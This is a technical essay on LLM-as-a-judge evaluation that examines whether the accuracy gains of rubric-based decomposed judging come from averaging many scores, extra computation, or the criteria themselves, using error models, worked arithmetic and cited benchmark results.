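# Do gains from scoring many sub-criteria come from averaging, extra computation or the criteria themselves?

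## What decomposed judging changes besides the criteria

Researchers and companies now routinely use language models to grade the output of other language models. A model used this way, called a judge, either scores a single answer or picks the best of several. Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and they do reasonably well. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding by Zheng that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

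In holistic judging, the judge gives one overall score or preference. In decomposed judging, the judge answers several narrower questions about the same answer, and a formula combines the results into one score. Each question is called a criterion, and a list of criteria is a rubric. A criterion can be graded ("how clear is this, from 1 to 5?") or yes-or-no. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls yes-or-no rubrics "atomic" and graded ones "analytic".

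*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, includes a worked example. The question asks what ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, does in muscle contraction. The official answer is that ATP supplies the energy to detach the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. A language model derives three yes-or-no criteria from this answer: ATP supplies energy for the process, the answer mentions the detachment of the cross-bridges, and the answer names actin and myosin. An answer that calls ATP an energy source and names both proteins but omits the detachment meets two of the three criteria and scores 2/3 × 10 = 6.67.

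A holistic judge would read the same answer and return a single number, which might be 7, or 4 if the judge treats the missing mechanism as the whole point of the question.

Switching from one question to many changes several things besides the criteria, and some of those changes could raise accuracy on their own. They may therefore explain some or all of the gains that decomposed judging often shows in published comparisons, which are usually credited to breaking up the question.

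### How researchers measure accuracy

One kind of test uses preference labels. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, use RewardBench 2, where each question has four responses, one of which is the right choice. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10 and gets credit only if the right response scores higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counts as an error.

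The other kind compares the judge's scores with scores from human experts. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Constant offsets don't affect it, so a judge that marks every answer one point too low still gets r = 1. Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement, corrected for chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses both measures and takes an average human–human kappa of 0.801 as its reference point.

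The correction for chance can be large. When Santos and colleagues had two people check 200 criterion verdicts, they agreed with each other 94.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.82. The judge agreed with one of them 89.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.69. These figures show that the judge applies each criterion much as a person would, but they don't measure whether the combined score matches a person's judgment of the whole answer.

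In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three judges rank 16 models on 1,000 Portuguese conversations. With holistic scores, the two judges who disagreed most gave only 7 models the same rank. With yes-or-no criteria, that number rose to 14, and to all 16 after the researchers filtered out weak criteria. They conclude that decomposing the judgement matters more than the choice of judge. However, none of these figures involves a human grader, and the filter used verdicts from the same judges on the same 16 models, so the unfiltered figure of 14 is better evidence. With about 13 criteria per conversation, each model's unfiltered score also pools nearly 13,000 verdicts, compared with 1,000 holistic scores, and pooling alone would make a ranking more stable.

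### One call or many

"Decomposed judging" covers three set-ups that use very different amounts of computation. In the one that uses the least, the judge receives all the criteria in one call and returns a list of verdicts, as in *BLUEX v2* and *Prosa*.

Another option is to make one call per criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric judges, does this by default because of the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the scores for others. The set-up that uses the most computation makes several calls per criterion. Autorubric supports this by sending every criterion to several judges, so five judges and eight criteria require 40 calls.

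Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) later compared the one-call and call-per-criterion set-ups directly in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, giving three judges identical criteria on nine sets of human-labelled answers. They call the one-call mode "holistic", but the judge still returns a verdict on every criterion, so it counts as decomposed judging here. Separate calls took 5,003 requests per judge, compared with 1,021 for joint calls. For one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, the separate calls used about three times as many prompt tokens and 1.5 times as many output tokens, and cost 1.8 times as much.

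The extra calls improved accuracy very little. Of 27 comparisons between the set-ups, only two showed differences that stayed significant under the researchers' main test after correction for multiple comparisons. Both were on learner essays and favoured the joint call by about 6 points. So if decomposed judging does beat holistic judging, it probably isn't because each criterion gets its own call.

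### What changes together

Suppose a team replaces one holistic call on a 1–5 scale with eight criterion calls on the same scale, and averages the eight scores.

| What changes | One holistic call | Eight criterion calls |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 1 | 8 |
| Text the judge writes | one rationale | up to eight rationales |
| Possible final scores | 5 | 33 |
| Wordings of the question | 1 | 8 |
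| Information in the prompt | the task and the answer | the same, plus whatever the criteria reveal |
| What the judge assesses | overall quality | eight named qualities |

Only the last row is what people usually mean when they say that decomposition works.

The number of samples matters because judges are noisy. In an experiment reported in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), each judge rated the same response ten times. Even for the steadiest models, individual ratings matched the most common one only 70–80% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word, does not remove the noise. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent identical requests twice, 7% to 14% of the verdicts changed, and two of their three judges ran at temperature 0.

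Averaging reduces per-call noise, the part of a judge's error that changes from one call to the next, but not shared error, the part that recurs in every call on an item. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a panel of human raters. Calling those judges again would produce the same mistakes.

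A judge's scores for the same answer on different criteria also tend to be correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures this correlation for twelve judges scoring essays, after a statistical model has accounted for each essay's general level. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a rubric of five criteria behaved as though it measured two or three things. Such overlap lowers the effective number of scores, which is how many independent scores would reduce noise as much as the correlated ones do. For eight criteria, it could be well below eight (the next section has the formula).

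Decomposed judging can make a judge write more even when the number of calls stays fixed. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges that each made a single call, with the same model, the same inputs and equally detailed instructions. On questions with long lists of answers, the judge that had to break the answer into claims wrote a median of 269–348 tokens, depending on the model, while the holistic judge wrote 118–161. Writing more before reaching a verdict gives a model more room to reason, which could by itself lead to better scores.

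Decomposed judging also makes the scoring scale finer, which matters because many answers tie on a coarse scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge using a 1–5 scale agreed with GPT-4's preferences 50.1% of the time when ties counted as errors, and 92.6% when ties counted as correct. Breaking those ties even slightly better than chance would raise the 50.1% figure a lot. Lail and Markham reduced ties from 20.4% to 4.5% of questions without adding criteria, by averaging eight holistic scores per response instead of taking one.

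Decomposition can also make the scale coarser. The ATP answer can only score 0, 3.33, 6.67 or 10. Few experiments separate this effect from decomposition's other effects. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) notes that experiments rarely treat the design of the numerical scale as a separate variable.

Wording that varies across sub-criteria works a bit like extra samples, because it helps average out the effects of any one phrasing. If the wording of one of eight sub-criteria makes the judge more lenient, it affects only that score, whereas bias from the wording of a single holistic prompt affects every score when the prompt is repeated.

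Decomposed judging can also change what information the judge has, because criteria can reveal the answer. The ATP criteria come from the official solution, so a judge that reads them doesn't need the knowledge of biology that a holistic judge without the solution would need. A fair comparison gives both judges the same material, which is easy to arrange. In the holistic protocol that *Prosa* reproduces, for example, the judge reads the checklist as guidance and then returns a single score.

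### DeCE, a large gain with an unclear cause

DeCE (Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation) shows how hard it is to separate these changes after the fact. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) developed it at Thomson Reuters to grade answers to legal questions, and they describe it in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*. Attorney editors wrote a gold answer for each question and marked which information was required and which was merely helpful.

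The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then works through four prompts. It turns the required information into a checklist of criteria and marks the answer yes or no on every criterion in a single call. The share of criteria met is recall, R. Separately, it lists the claims in the answer and checks them all against the gold answer in one call. The share of claims supported is precision, P. In the paper's illustration, an answer meets 3 of 4 criteria and has 4 of 6 claims supported, so R = 0.75 and P = 0.67. The final score is F2 = 5PR / (4P + R), which weights recall more heavily than precision and is 0.73 in this example.

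On 100 answers that legal experts had graded, DeCE's scores correlated with the experts' at r = 0.78, compared with r = 0.35 for a holistic judge that gave each answer one score from 0 to 4. *Thomson* (2026), written by DeCE's developers, credits the decomposition into criteria with closing most of the gap between a naive judge and the experts.

Access to the gold answer does not explain DeCE's advantage over the holistic judge, because both had it. The holistic judge also used the same Claude model and received the retrieved legal documents and some graded examples. It had instructions to reason step by step and to penalise only missing required information. Two other baselines, GPTScore and G-Eval, also ran on Claude with the gold answer and reported precision and recall. They reached 0.48 and 0.42, so splitting the score into precision and recall is not enough to explain the gap either.

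DeCE differs from the holistic judge in more than its criteria. It uses four prompts instead of one and has to give a reason for every verdict. It averages several verdicts per answer, with 979 criteria across 224 questions (a little over four each) plus the claim checks. Its scale is also much finer. The holistic judge gave its top mark to 71.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, so it could not tell those answers apart. Yu and colleagues did not test a holistic judge with repeated calls or a matched token budget. Repeated calls would have done little anyway because the holistic judge ran at temperature 0, so a fair averaging control would need a higher temperature.

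The choice of yardstick is, I think, a bigger problem than any of these.

The 0.78 and the 0.35 both measure agreement with an F2 score that came from experts grading criterion by criterion, much as DeCE does. The experts also gave overall 0–4 scores to a set of GPT-4o answers, and the holistic judge correlates better with those scores (r = 0.59) than DeCE does (r = 0.46). Each method agrees better with expert scores that were produced the way it produces its own. Only one expert graded each answer, so we can't tell how well two experts would have agreed.

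### Three explanations and their controls

If the gain comes from averaging, then repeated holistic scoring, which asks the judge the same holistic question several times and averages the scores, should produce the same gain. If it comes from extra computation, then a compute-matched holistic judge, with the same budget of calls, output tokens, total tokens or money, should do as well. If it comes from the content of the criteria, then arbitrary criteria, used as placebos with no relevance to the evaluation, should not produce it.

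A real gain may well come from a mixture of averaging, extra computation and the criteria themselves. The structure gain is the part that can still be attributed to the content of the criteria once averaging and computation are matched.

If most of the gain comes from averaging, a team can skip the rubric, ask the simple question eight times and average the scores. Lail and Markham do this with an API setting that returns eight completions and charges for the prompt once. The team then doesn't have to write or check criteria, whereas legal experts in the DeCE study reviewed all 979 criteria.

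The source of the gain also affects what people can do with the criterion scores. Rao and Callison-Burch use Autorubric's scores to revise AI agents and train models, reasoning that a system can improve on the criteria it fails. That only makes sense if a low clarity score reflects a problem with clarity. If the eight scores are mostly noisy readings of one general impression, their average may be accurate even though the individual scores give very little information about what to improve.

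There is some evidence for this worry. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much a judge's own criterion scores can explain of the variation in its overall verdict, even allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The share was 74% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so anyone who took DeepSeek's criterion scores as the reasons for its verdict would mostly be wrong.

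## How averaging many scores raises accuracy

Averaging is the easiest of the three explanations to express as a formula. A simple model of a judge's errors predicts how much extra scores alone should improve accuracy.

### A model of the judge's errors

A judge scores two answers to the same question, one of which really is better. The judged difference is the better answer's score minus the worse answer's score. The judge gets the pair right whenever this difference is positive.

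The model treats the judged difference as the sum of a true gap, d, shared error and per-call noise. Shared error varies from pair to pair with standard deviation t, and per-call noise has standard deviation s. Shared error arises, for example, when a judge overrates long answers and the worse answer is longer. A judge that is equally harsh on everything adds to neither error, because the harshness lowers both scores equally and cancels out in the difference.

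Averaging m scores per answer leaves the true gap and the shared error as they were, but divides the variance of the noise (its squared standard deviation) by m. Variances of independent errors add up, so the total error has a standard deviation of √(t² + s²/m). If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

accuracy = Φ( d / √(t² + s²/m) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Φ(0) is 50%, which is guessing, and Φ(1) is 84%.

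Suppose d = 0.5, t = 0.6 and s = 1.2, all in points on the judge's scale. With one score per answer, the total error is √(0.36 + 1.44) = 1.34, and accuracy is Φ(0.373), or 64.5%. Averaging eight scores reduces the total error to √(0.36 + 0.18) = 0.73 and raises accuracy to 75.2%.

In this model, the content of the criteria affects accuracy only if it changes the errors or the gap. A narrow question might be easier to answer consistently, for instance, which would lower s. Asking "how good is this answer?" eight times gives 75.2% accuracy, and so do eight criteria with the same d, t and s. A team that replaced one holistic call with eight criterion calls could therefore gain almost 11 points from averaging alone, though it might well credit the rubric.

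The gains also shrink quickly. Averaging two scores gives 68.5% accuracy, four gives 72.2% and sixteen gives 77.2%. Accuracy cannot exceed Φ(0.5/0.6) = 79.8% however many scores are averaged, because on the remaining 20% of pairs the shared error outweighs the true gap and the average settles on the wrong answer.

Averaging lowers accuracy on pairs where the judge's long-run average scores favor the worse answer. If they put the worse answer ahead by 0.3 points, a single noisy score still picks the right answer 40% of the time by chance, while the average of eight scores picks it only 24% of the time. Averaging raises accuracy overall because the long-run averages favor the better answer more often than the worse one.

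Real judges can be noisy enough for averaging to matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from differences between calls on the same question. The other 55.3% can include consistent bias, such as overrating long answers on every call, although the paper attributes it to genuine differences in quality.

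### Correlated scores and the effective number

The same result can be written in terms of correlation, which makes it easier to compare repeated questions with different criteria. Let v be the error variance of a single score, and r the correlation between the errors of any two scores. The sum of m scores contains m variances of size v and m(m − 1) covariances of size rv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean:

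[mv + m(m − 1)rv] / m² = v( r + (1 − r)/m )

The second part shrinks as m grows, but vr stays the same. For repeats of one question, all the correlation comes from shared error, so r = t²/(t² + s²). In the example, r is 0.36/1.80 = 0.2. With eight scores, the formula gives 1.80 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.54, the same as 0.36 + 0.18.

The mean of n independent scores would have a variance of v/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives the effective number of scores:

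n = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Eight scores with r = 0.2 are equivalent to 8/2.4 = 3.3 independent ones. As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such scores would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The next table varies only the correlation. The gap stays at 0.5 and the single-score variance at 1.80, so the accuracy of one score is always 64.5%.

| Error correlation r | Effective number of 8 scores | Accuracy with 8 scores | Accuracy with unlimited scores |
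|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 85.4% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 70.6% | 72.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67.8% | 68.5% |

Averaging scores on different criteria could beat averaging repeats simply because the errors overlap less. Suppose repeats of the holistic question have r = 0.2 and eight criteria have r = 0.1. The criteria then reach 79.1%, which is 3.9 points more than the repeats. A study that compared the criteria only with a single holistic call would report a rise from 64.5% to 79.1%, although repeating the holistic question would have produced nearly three-quarters of that rise.

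If errors are as correlated as the criterion scores in the essay-scoring study described earlier (0.26 on average), averaging eight criterion scores reduces error about as much as averaging 2.8 independent scores. Across that study's twelve judges, the equivalent number of independent scores ranges from 1.8 to 3.9.

Researchers have applied the formula to panels of different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, but a calculation without this assumption gave 2.16. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with a mean error correlation of 0.206 were worth 3.51 independent ones.

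The r in the formula has to be a correlation between errors. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on judge panels, instead uses correlations between the judges' scores to calculate the limit 1/r, and concludes that a panel can never be worth more than about 2.0 judges on two datasets and 1.4 on a third. This probably undervalues the panels, because good judges' scores also correlate when the judges are right.

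### Reliability and the Spearman–Brown formula

Test designers have used nearly the same formula since 1910, when Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a way to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. Reliability here means repeatability. If R is the correlation between two sets of scores that the same judge gives to the same answers, then the averages of m scores have a reliability of

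R_m = mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

This is R multiplied by the effective-number formula, with R in place of r. R is a correlation between whole scores, including real differences in quality, so a high R is desirable, whereas a high r means that the scores repeat the same mistakes.

The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* had single-score reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.77. Averaging eight scores would raise these to 0.92 and 0.96, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

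The formula predicts reliability, though, and a reliable judge can still be inaccurate. Classical test theory, the framework behind the formula, defines a "true score" as the average over endless repeats. For a judge, that average includes any error the repeats share, so a judge can be perfectly reliable while always overrating long answers. In the worked example, reliability approaches 1 as more scores are averaged, but accuracy never passes 79.8%.

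The same problem affects Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently a set of items measures one thing. When all the items have the same variance, alpha equals the Spearman–Brown formula with the average correlation between items in place of R. If a single impression influences a judge's scores on all eight criteria, those scores correlate strongly and alpha goes up. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that clustered errors can raise alpha, so a judge with a higher alpha is not necessarily more accurate. The paper also points out that repeated samples from one prompt measure only the randomness in generating the output. Researchers have to vary the prompt's wording to measure how much the verdicts depend on it.

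In that paper's data, the judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent from an answer but wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. This looks much more like shared error than per-call noise, so rewriting those five lines would probably help more than calling the judge again.

### Finer scales and fewer ties

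The normal model treats scores as continuous, so it leaves out the gain from breaking ties. One yes-or-no check allows two possible scores, while adding up five checks allows six.

Suppose the better answer passes each check 70% of the time, the worse one 50% of the time, and the verdicts are independent.

| Method | Better answer ahead | Tie | Worse answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 35.0% | 50.0% | 15.0% |
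| Five checks, summed | 63.5% | 20.4% | 16.1% |

Accuracy rises from 35.0% to 63.5% (28.5 points) if ties count as errors, but only from 60.0% to 73.7% (13.7 points) if a coin flip settles each tie. Published comparisons should therefore state how the benchmark treats ties. The arithmetic is the same whether the five checks are five different criteria or the same question asked five times.

The rule for combining the checks also matters. If an answer must pass all five checks to get credit, only two final scores are possible, and the two answers tie 81% of the time.

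Averaging repeated scores for one question produces a finer scale only if the judge's scores vary. Suppose a judge's underlying rating of an answer is 3.4, but it can return only whole numbers. If it returns 3 on 60% of calls and 4 on the other 40%, the average will be near 3.4. If it rounds to 3 every time, the average will stay at 3. Averaging across different criteria can produce a finer scale even when the judge is perfectly repeatable, because an answer can get 3 for clarity and 4 for detail, which average to 3.5. At temperature 0, a rubric could therefore beat repeated holistic scoring partly because its scale is finer.

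### What research on human judgment found

Decision researchers studied the same question in people decades before language models existed. They asked whether someone choosing between jobs does better by rating pay, location and other attributes separately and combining the ratings, or by rating each job as a whole.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out the random error in a probability that someone builds up from parts. For example, a manager can estimate the chance that a project will finish late by splitting it according to whether there is a strike:

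Pr(late) = Pr(late | strike) × Pr(strike) + Pr(late | no strike) × Pr(no strike)

Suppose the manager knows that the chance of a strike is exactly 50%, and estimates each of the two conditional probabilities with an independent error of 10 percentage points. The combined estimate has an error of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points, which is smaller than that of a direct estimate with an error of 10 points. If the chance of a strike is 90%, one of the two estimates gets 90% of the weight and the combined error is 9.1 points, so decomposition reduces the error very little.

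Cho (1992) reports in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* that Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer concluded that splitting a judgment into parts can reduce error considerably, especially when people can assess the parts more precisely than the whole. They also concluded that adding more parts helps only up to a point.

Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, extended the analysis to ratings that people combine in a weighted sum, which is how most rubrics work. Cho uses a formula for the random error of such a sum. If X is the rating on an attribute, W is its weight, and all the errors are independent, then

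variance of the total = Σ W²σ_X² + Σ X²σ_W²

where σ_X and σ_W are the standard deviations of the errors in the ratings and the weights.

With fixed, equal weights, the second sum disappears and the formula reduces to ordinary averaging. Averaging four equally noisy attributes halves the standard deviation compared with one rating, and each attribute after the fifth lowers it by less than 10%.

If people also have to judge the weights, decomposition can increase random error. For example, if two attributes each have a rating of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0.5, and every rating and weight has an error of 0.1, the total has an error of 0.13. A single, equally noisy holistic rating would have an error of 0.1. A rubric with fixed weights avoids this added error, but a judge that chose new weights for every answer would reintroduce it.

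Decomposition is therefore most likely to lower random error when the parts are fairly independent and about equally important, and when people can judge each one well. These conditions are close to those that Cho attributes to Armstrong (1985). Noisy weights can reverse the benefit, as can parts that are much harder to judge than the whole.

How much harder each criterion can be to score than the whole, without making the rubric noisier, depends on the comparison. The average of eight equally weighted criterion scores with an error correlation of 0.2 has 0.3 times the error variance of one criterion score. Each criterion score could therefore have 3.3 times the error variance of a holistic score before the rubric became noisier than a single holistic score. Compared with the average of eight holistic scores with the same error correlation, the rubric is noisier as soon as each criterion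 score is noisier than a holistic score.

Decomposition also brings errors that averaging can't remove. Cho notes that people may choose attributes that are incomplete, redundant or irrelevant, and suggests that this modelling error could grow as they split a problem further. Total error would then fall at first and later rise. Weber and colleagues (1988), whose study Cho reviews, found that people gave an attribute more total weight after researchers split it into more detailed parts. An equally weighted rubric does this automatically. If factual accuracy is one of four criteria, it counts for 25% of the score, but if the designer splits it into three, it makes up three of six criteria and counts for 50%.

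Experiments mostly found the expected drop in random error. Ravinder, in *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, had two groups rate options both as wholes and attribute by attribute. The decomposed ratings had significantly less random error, and using five attributes instead of three made no significant difference. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, and their decomposed probabilities were more reliable and more accurate than their direct ones.

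The results for rankings are weaker. Cho asked 24 students to rate six hypothetical jobs in two sessions, two weeks apart, on anything from one overall scale to twelve specific attributes. With more attributes, the scores differed significantly less between sessions, but the correlation between sessions did not change significantly. Cho concludes that rating attributes separately may not make people's order of preference more consistent.

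Morera and Budescu (1998) found a clearer exception in *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making*. They tested the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular decomposition method, and their results on how stable people's rankings were over time went against the principle that dividing a problem improves judgment. A related doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997), reports that the benefit depends on which outcome researchers measure.

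One possible reason for Cho's mixed result is that averaging across attributes pulls the totals for different jobs closer together. Scores then vary less between sessions even if the ranking of the jobs is no more stable.

The same thing could happen to a language model judge. Suppose one answer is two points better than another on factual accuracy and equal on the other seven criteria. The averages then differ by 0.25 points, half the gap in the worked example. With the same t and s, the average of the eight scores is higher for the better answer 63.3% of the time, slightly less than the 64.5% for the single holistic call.

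## Repeated holistic scoring as a baseline

Repeated holistic scoring avoids this dilution because every score covers the whole answer. It is also the simplest way to measure how much of a rubric's advantage comes from averaging.

Researchers send the single-call holistic judge's prompt, unchanged, m times for each answer. They use a temperature above 0 so that the replies can differ, and no reply can draw on an earlier one. They then average each answer's m scores, and the answer with the highest average wins. For a comparison with a rubric that uses eight criterion calls, m should be eight. Repeating the question also multiplies the text that the judge writes, so this control matches some of the rubric's extra computation as well as its averaging.

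### Averaging or voting

Some studies take a majority vote over the repeated scores instead of their mean, which usually weakens the baseline. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 8 on 60% of calls and a 9 on the rest, and gives answer B an 8 on 60% of calls and a 7 on the rest. The means are 8.4 and 7.6, but a vote over many calls ends in a tie at 8 because it discards the minority scores, which are the only sign that the judge prefers A.

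Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used the probability that a judge assigned to each score from 1 to 9, without making repeated calls. They compared the most probable score with the probability-weighted mean. When the judge gives a score without an explanation, the average of repeated scores would approach that mean as the number of repeats grows. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, although ties earned half credit.

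Almost all of the improvement from using the mean score instead of the most probable score came from breaking ties. With GPT-4o scoring answers one at a time and without explanations, the mean raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. The most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those, 22 points better than a coin flip. Breaking ties therefore accounts for about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

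When a judge writes an explanation before scoring, the explanation largely determines the score. For GPT-4o, explaining first reduced the standard deviation of the score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated scoring therefore has to generate a new explanation each time, because resampling only the final number would miss most of the variation.

Voting can still improve on a single call. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the consensus of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than one run did on average.

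### Why temperature 0 handicaps the baseline

Repeated scores barely differ at temperature 0, so averaging them changes little. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a test in which a judge scored 30 responses five times each. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The averaged scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the true levels at all three temperatures, so the added noise did no harm after averaging. It also brought no visible benefit, but the responses came from three widely spaced levels, which are easy to put in order.

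On a harder task, Lail and Markham found that eight calls to GPT-5.4 raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% at temperature 0 and from 71.7% to 81.5% at temperature 1. The higher temperature lowered a single call's accuracy by only 0.8 points but more than doubled the gain from repeated calls, from 4.6 to 9.8 points.

The 4.6 points exist only because commercial models still vary at temperature 0. Lail and Markham suspect rounding differences in the graphics chips and the lack of a fixed random seed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* more specifically attributes the variation to servers processing requests in batches whose size changes with demand. A different batch size can slightly change the rounding in the calculation, enough to change which of two close candidates the model picks as the next word. A team that averages repeated scores at temperature 0 is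 therefore averaging over variation caused by server load.

Temperature 0 can also make a single call worse. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) compared single calls at temperatures 0 and 1 on student answers. For GPT-5.4 nano, agreement with human raters (Cohen's kappa) was 0.56 at temperature 0 and 0.75 at temperature 1. For GPT-5.4 mini, it was 0.67 at temperature 0 and 0.76 at temperature 1. Temperature made almost no difference for the full GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash.

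### Eight calls on RewardBench 2

Lail and Markham tested repeated holistic scoring on 1,753 of the four-answer questions in RewardBench 2, counting ties for first place as errors. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time (*RewardBench 2*, 2025). The judge reads one answer at a time, considers six general qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and writes a short explanation before its score. It scores each answer eight times, giving 32 scores per question.

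| Calls per answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

The prompt never changes, so none of these gains can come from adding criteria. A rubric that raised GPT-5.4 from 71.7% to 80% with eight calls would look successful against the usual baseline, but it would do slightly worse than asking the original question eight times.

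In all three models, about 70% of the gain arrives by the third call, and the gain then flattens as the error model predicts. The weakest model gains the most, 19.1 points, and eight calls to it almost match a single call to the full model at 0.4 times the cost. Eight calls to the full model cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt once.

GPT-5.4 improved in all five categories. It gained 13.7 points on mathematics, between 10 and 12 on factual accuracy, relevance and following precise instructions, and 4.8 on safety, where it started at 87.3%. *RewardBench 2* weights categories equally in its official score, whereas Lail and Markham pool all the questions. Weighting their five categories equally gives 65.8% for one call and 76.0% for eight, which is about the same gain as pooling gives.

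The paper's first version, from April 2026, covered only GPT models. A June revision added two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 72.3% to 82.7%, much like GPT-5.4. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, reached 84.8% with eight calls.

Both researchers work at Composo AI, an evaluation company, and the results come from one benchmark and a single round of data collection. They also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, but note that reasoning might itself reduce noise and so replace some of the repeats. This is plausible for GPT-5.4 given Frohn's data, in which a low reasoning setting raised its kappa from 0.70 to 0.76, while a vote over seven calls without reasoning reached only 0.71.

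### How much of the gain is broken ties

The number of tied questions fell from 353 with one call to GPT-5.4 to 77 with eight calls. The breakdown below assumes that a tie means a shared top score.

| GPT-5.4 | Right answer ahead | Tie | Wrong answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Eight calls | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |

Outright wrong choices nearly doubled because averaging made the judge choose in cases where it previously had not. But these additional choices were right more often than wrong.

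The size of the gain therefore depends on the tie rule. If ties were broken at random and every tie was between the right answer and one wrong answer, accuracy would be 81.9% for one call and 83.8% for eight, a gain of 1.9 points. If every tie included all four answers, the gain would be 5.8 points. It would stay at 9.8 points only if the right answer was never among those tied.

Other papers count ties differently. *IRPM* (2026) gives ties half credit and reports that averaging eight scores removes most ties. *IsoVRBench* (2026), which tests models that score videos, counts ties as errors in its main results and leaves them out in a second analysis. Only three of its nine models keep the same rank under both rules, and one moves from seventh to second.

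A rubric's finer scale also breaks ties, so under the strict rule the rubric has an advantage over a single holistic call regardless of its criteria. Comparing the rubric with repeated holistic scoring removes much of that advantage, but the two methods can still leave different numbers of ties, so a study should report accuracy under both rules.

### Adding a criterion without decomposing the judgment

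Lail and Markham also added one sentence to the holistic prompt, chosen to suit the category of question. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. They fixed the five sentences before collecting any data.

| Judge | One call | One call + criterion | Eight calls | Eight calls + criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
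| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | – | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 84.8% | 85.8% |

This experiment measures what the content of a criterion adds, because the number of scores stays the same and the prompt grows by only a sentence. It doesn't measure the effect of decomposition, because the judge still gives one overall score instead of scoring each quality separately and combining the scores with a formula. A rubric might do better than the added sentence because it makes the judge check each point, or worse because it gives minor points too much weight.

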